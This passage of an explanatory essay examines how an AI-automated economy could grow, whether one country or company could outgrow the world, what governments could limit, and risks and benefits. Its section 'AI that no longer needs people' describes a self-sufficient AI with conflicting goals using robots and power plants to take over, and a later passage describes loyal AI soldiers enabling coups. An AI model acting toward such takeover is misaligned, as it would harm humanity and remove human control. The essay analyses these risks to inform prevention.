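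Countries that allowed the robots would still face pressure to reinvest. *The AI industrial explosion part 1* compares two initially equal economies that could each grow at 0.8 a year. After two years, the one that reinvests everything is about twice as large as the one that reinvests half, and after five years it is 7.4 times as large.

This comparison overstates the early penalty because it assumes both economies already have the fastest-growing mix of industries. In *The AI industrial explosion part 2*, which starts from today's economy, electricity generation takes 3.8 years to quadruple if people reinvest as much as possible and 4.5 years if they reinvest at most half. A country that kept half its output for consumption would be only about eight months behind at that point.

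A country that broke a worldwide ban would also need time to catch up with everyone else. The table assumes that the rest of the world doesn't grow and that the country has already built the right industries.

| Country's share of world output at the start | Time to match the rest of the world, doubling every year | The same, doubling every 16 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 years | 23 weeks |
| 1% | 6.6 years | 15 weeks |
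| 5% | 4.2 years | 10 weeks |
| 25% | 1.6 years | 4 weeks |

If a small country's factories doubled every year, other countries would have years to notice and cut off its supplies, or to start building their own, but if they doubled every 16 days, there might be less time than it takes to negotiate sanctions. The country could also become dangerous long before it matched everyone else, especially if it mostly made weapons. A ban would therefore be easier to enforce before anyone had developed the fastest technology.

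### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson suggests that if nobody held back the growth, the leading AI country could eventually produce more than 99 percent of the world's output without attacking anyone.

That couldn't happen if every country grew at the same steady rate, because their relative sizes would never change. But Davidson expects growth to accelerate as output increases, so a larger economy would grow faster than a smaller one. He illustrates this with the formula

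*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*)

where *Y*₀ is a country's output at the start, *t* is time and *k* sets the pace. Suppose one country has 60 percent of world output and grows at 30 percent a year at first, while the rest has 40 percent and grows at 20 percent. After three years the leader has 86 percent of world output, and about four months later it has 98 percent. The formula soon gives infinite output, so it can only describe the period before physical limits slow the leader down.

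One of Davidson's objections to his own argument is that countries that trade grow together, so the leader would need more than half of world output to outgrow all the others combined, and the United States has only about a quarter. But Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and if American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the American share would reach 73 percent. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

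No country can make everything it needs. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. He thinks a country might accept this because it would recover so quickly, but the speed of recovery depends on how fast its economy grows. Recovery takes 1.6 doublings, which is 11 days if output doubles weekly but 19 months if it doubles yearly.

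Davidson finds the spread of technology a more convincing objection. Copying an invention is easier than making it, and preventing anyone from taking apart an exported robot seems unrealistic. Most of the world's factories and workers are also outside the United States. American AI companies would compete to sell their services to, say, German manufacturers, so many new robots would be built in Germany and would build more there. He concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only through a large, coordinated effort to stop others copying its technology. He calls his analysis speculative.

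A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, the LessWrong version of the essay, thinks secrets would be easier to keep once AI did the research, because no human employees would know them. The commenter also thinks even a small nation with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could outgrow everyone else unless others attacked or embargoed it.

#### Space and single companies

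A temporary lead could become permanent if the leader used it to claim resources in space. Whoever controlled most of the Sun's energy would be far richer than everyone else. Davidson isn't sure that the leader could take more than its share of world output, since a country with 60 percent of output might get only 60 percent of the new resources. But a country that had already reached 90 percent could make its lead permanent before others caught up.

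Davidson also considers whether one company could outgrow the world. Suppose it had a monopoly on the best AI, bought $1 trillion of equipment and then had nine months before a rival caught up. If its equipment doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion worth, more than the roughly $400 trillion in the rest of the world. With yearly doubling, it would have only $1.7 trillion. Davidson first thought monthly doubling unlikely so early, but later found it more plausible because AI might already be far beyond human level when the build-out began.

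#### Whether authoritarian states would have an advantage

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that authoritarian countries might grow faster because they can make people save more and may be more willing to ignore environmental rules. At Binder's rate of 0.8 a year, a country that reinvested 70 percent of its output would be 2.2 times as large after five years as one that started at the same size and reinvested 50 percent. China already invests about 40 percent of its GDP, roughly twice the American share.

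Democracies can also hold down consumption when their citizens feel threatened. The United States devoted around 40 percent of its output to the military at the peak of the Second World War. Persuading voters to accept such sacrifices for robots might be harder. In *The Robot Revolution Will Trigger New Fault Lines for Democracies*, Hiebert expects public anxiety about humanlike robots to be hardest to manage in open societies.

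### What governments could limit

A government could slow growth most directly by limiting the supply of electricity, since every factory needs it. If it allowed electricity generation to grow by 10 percent a year, the supply would be 2.6 times as large after ten years, compared with 1,024 times if it doubled every year. Output could grow faster than the electricity supply only if factories used energy more efficiently. The limit would have to cover private power plants, or companies would build their own.

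Planning permits could also slow the growth, because mines, factories and solar farms all need land. Inspectors could require each plant to pass a safety check before another like it is built. But permits only work within a country's borders, and AI could overwhelm the officials who issue them. Sam Hammond, chief economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, has discussed with Forethought how AI might flood courts and regulators with work, and how it might help enforce existing laws more fully.

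The supply of advanced chips is easier to control because few companies make them. The United States already restricts sales of AI chips to China. According to Binder, it also briefly put export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model a few days after its release. These controls are meant to keep American technology from rivals, not to slow automation at home. Davidson thinks the most likely way for a group of countries to outgrow the rest is for the United States and its allies to extend these controls.

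Governments could also keep people in one essential job, such as running chip factories. A fixed supply of any essential input eventually limits growth, as with the imported parts of the lunar factory. But companies and other countries would have a strong incentive to automate that job.

Liability law would make companies pay for the harm their machines cause, which would encourage them to test new designs before building thousands of them. But it works badly when the damage exceeds what the company is worth, because a firm worth $10 billion can lose at most $10 billion, even if its mistake does $1 trillion of damage. Governments could require insurance, but insurers would also run out of money in a large enough disaster.

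All these limits would be more stable if the main industrial countries agreed on them. At present governments are more interested in moving faster. In 2023, for example, China's industry ministry set a goal of mass-producing humanoid robots by 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that he expects competition between the United States and China to override normal safety considerations.

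### Earlier attempts at restraint

Countries have sometimes given up valuable technologies on their own. Germany closed its last nuclear power plants in 2023, but China kept building new ones. Dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts have a contract until 2030 barring equipment that works without human involvement, while China has operated highly automated ports since 2017. These cases support Binder, since restraint in one country didn't spread to its rivals. They also show that countries can tolerate falling behind, at least when the disadvantage is small.

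International agreements have a mixed record. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain and Japan agreed to stop building most battleships and to keep their fleets in a ratio of about 5 to 5 to 3. Battleships took years to build and were hard to hide, and the ratio meant that no country had to fear falling further behind. But navies spent more on cruisers, and Japan left the treaty at the end of 1936. A limit on robots might likewise shift investment to machines it didn't cover.

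The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly employed tens of thousands of people to develop them. The treaty had no inspection system. By contrast, the Montreal Protocol of 1987 almost eliminated chlorofluorocarbons. It restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and companies could make substitutes. When emissions of one banned chemical rose again in the 2010s, scientists detected the increase in air measurements and traced much of it to eastern China. Emissions fell soon afterwards.

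An automated economy would be easier to observe than a biological weapons laboratory, at least while it depended on large factories. But it would be much harder to give up than battleships or refrigerants, because nothing else would produce the same wealth. None of the earlier technologies could have doubled a country's output every year, so the fact that countries agreed to limit them is only weak evidence that they would limit an automated economy.

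### How it could end in catastrophe

#### AI that no longer needs people

An AI system that got rid of humanity today would soon lose its electricity. A self-sufficient AI would not have that reason to keep people alive. If its goals also conflicted with people's, and it controlled enough robots and power plants, it could act on those goals. Forethought notes that many ways for AI to take over depend on it controlling new physical infrastructure, so a faster industrial explosion would make a takeover possible sooner.

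The speed of growth mainly affects how much warning people would have. Understanding the AI's goals matters more, because people who could recognise dangerous goals could refuse to give the AI control of factories. An economy that took 20 years to become self-sufficient would still be dangerous if nobody could tell what its AI's goals were. Self-sufficiency alone wouldn't cause a disaster, since an AI whose goal was for people to flourish would have no reason to harm them.

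#### Automated arsenals

The owners of an automated economy could also use it against other people. Binder points out that such an economy could make anything from artillery shells to drones without defence workers, and would need fewer and fewer soldiers to use them. A small country with automated factories could have far more firepower than a populous one without them. If output doubled every year, a country that started two years ahead would produce four times as much as its rival. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that nuclear war would be even more destructive if countries had a thousand times as many warheads.

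Forethought has also discussed whether a country that produces twice as much as a rival could have the equivalent of a 30-year lead in technology, enough for military dominance. That seems doubtful if the extra output comes from copying existing factories, which would produce more weapons but not better ones. It is more plausible if the country also has twice as many AI systems and laboratories doing research.

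Within a country, soldiers and officials can block a seizure of power by refusing to obey. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. Replacing soldiers and officials with machines that obeyed every order would remove that protection. Forethought's *Liberalism forever* discusses how an autocrat with loyal AI officials and soldiers could do without human supporters.

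The danger between countries depends heavily on speed, because a short head start matters much more when output doubles quickly. A coup depends on who controls the machines and could happen even in a slowly growing economy. Both dangers could arise even if people still understood the machines, since those giving the orders might know exactly what their weapons do. Governments could make coups harder by requiring several independent people to approve the use of force, or by designing military AI to refuse illegal orders.

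#### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose influence without anyone seizing power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people to run them. As AI replaces workers, officials and soldiers, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want. These changes can reinforce one another. For example, companies that no longer depend on human workers might use their wealth to weaken laws that protect people, which would make it easier to replace more workers.

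Binder makes a similar argument about taxes. Governments have had to listen to citizens because they needed them as taxpayers and soldiers, but rulers who live on oil money can often ignore them. He warns that full automation could "make every state a petrostate". Davidson told 80,000 Hours that industrialisation helped democracy because countries gained from having educated, free populations, and that AI could reverse this. Von Knebel (2026) also argues in *Tearing at the Seams?* that democracy arose under unusual conditions that may not last.

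But people can also have political power without being economically useful. Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy because it had strong democratic institutions before the oil arrived. Retired people in many countries have a lot of influence, although few of them work. Binder compares people to the horses that engines replaced, but unlike horses, people can vote and own the machines that replace them. People might keep their influence if they secured ownership and legal rights before they lost their jobs.

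Kulveit and colleagues think this would take substantial effort, including international coordination and extensive regulation. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one way their scenario could turn deadly, with people losing their jobs and becoming unable to afford basic necessities. It suggests managing how AI enters society and making sure people's needs are met, since making each AI system safer wouldn't address the loss of income.

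*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) questions whether AI would keep advancing without interruption while people lost influence, as such scenarios assume. Mass unemployment might cause unrest or a financial crisis, which could halt investment in AI. This objection is reasonable for the early stages, when AI companies still need customers, workers and political support, but it weakens as the machines supply more of their own needs.

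The basic cause of gradual disempowerment is that institutions stop needing people. It could happen in an economy growing at 3 percent a year, even if people understood every machine in it. Faster growth would leave less time to change laws, and less understanding would make the problem harder to notice.

#### Environmental damage

An automated economy could do enormous harm even if its machines worked as intended and its owners meant well. The clearest danger would come from burning coal to power its growth. People now emit about 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and roughly another 1,000 billion tonnes would bring global warming to about 2 °C. Emitting that much would take 25 years at the present rate, but only a little over four if emissions doubled every year.

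Clean energy would avoid most of those emissions, but solar farms and mines could still take over farmland and forests, and waste heat would eventually limit energy use on Earth. This danger depends on the total size of the economy and how it produces things. Faster growth makes it worse by leaving less time to respond, but the harm could occur even if people understood what was happening, as they already do with burning coal. Governments could reduce the danger with familiar methods such as emission limits and protected land, if competition didn't lead them to relax the rules.

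### What people could gain

The same machines could make nearly everyone much better off. Davidson and Hadshar write that cheap physical labour could help end hunger and disease and give everyone comforts that only the very rich have now. Binder estimates that everyone could have the living standard of a wealthy American within a decade or so of full automation.

His figures roughly fit this. After about four years of building up the right industries, an economy that reinvested half its output could grow tenfold in another five and a half years, which is slightly less than the goal requires.

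Holding back growth would also hold back its benefits. Nearly five million children under five die every year, mostly from causes that people already know how to prevent or treat. Abundant machines could build clinics, water systems and better housing where these children live. A complete ban would give up those benefits, but a limit on growth would only delay some of them. An economy that doubled every five years would still grow far faster than today's, increasing tenfold in 17 years, and people would have more time to check what the machines were doing.

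Poor people might not benefit from the growth. Many countries have escaped poverty by using cheap labour to make goods for richer ones. The Argument's *We may miss the sweatshops* warns that robots able to make everything could close off that route. People in countries without robots, valuable minerals or wealthy investors might then depend on aid from countries that had them. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, accepts that AI could bring abundance and unprecedented freedom, but thinks its political and economic risks have received too little attention. Governments could spread the gains by buying shares in the automated companies while they were still cheap enough and giving some to everyone.
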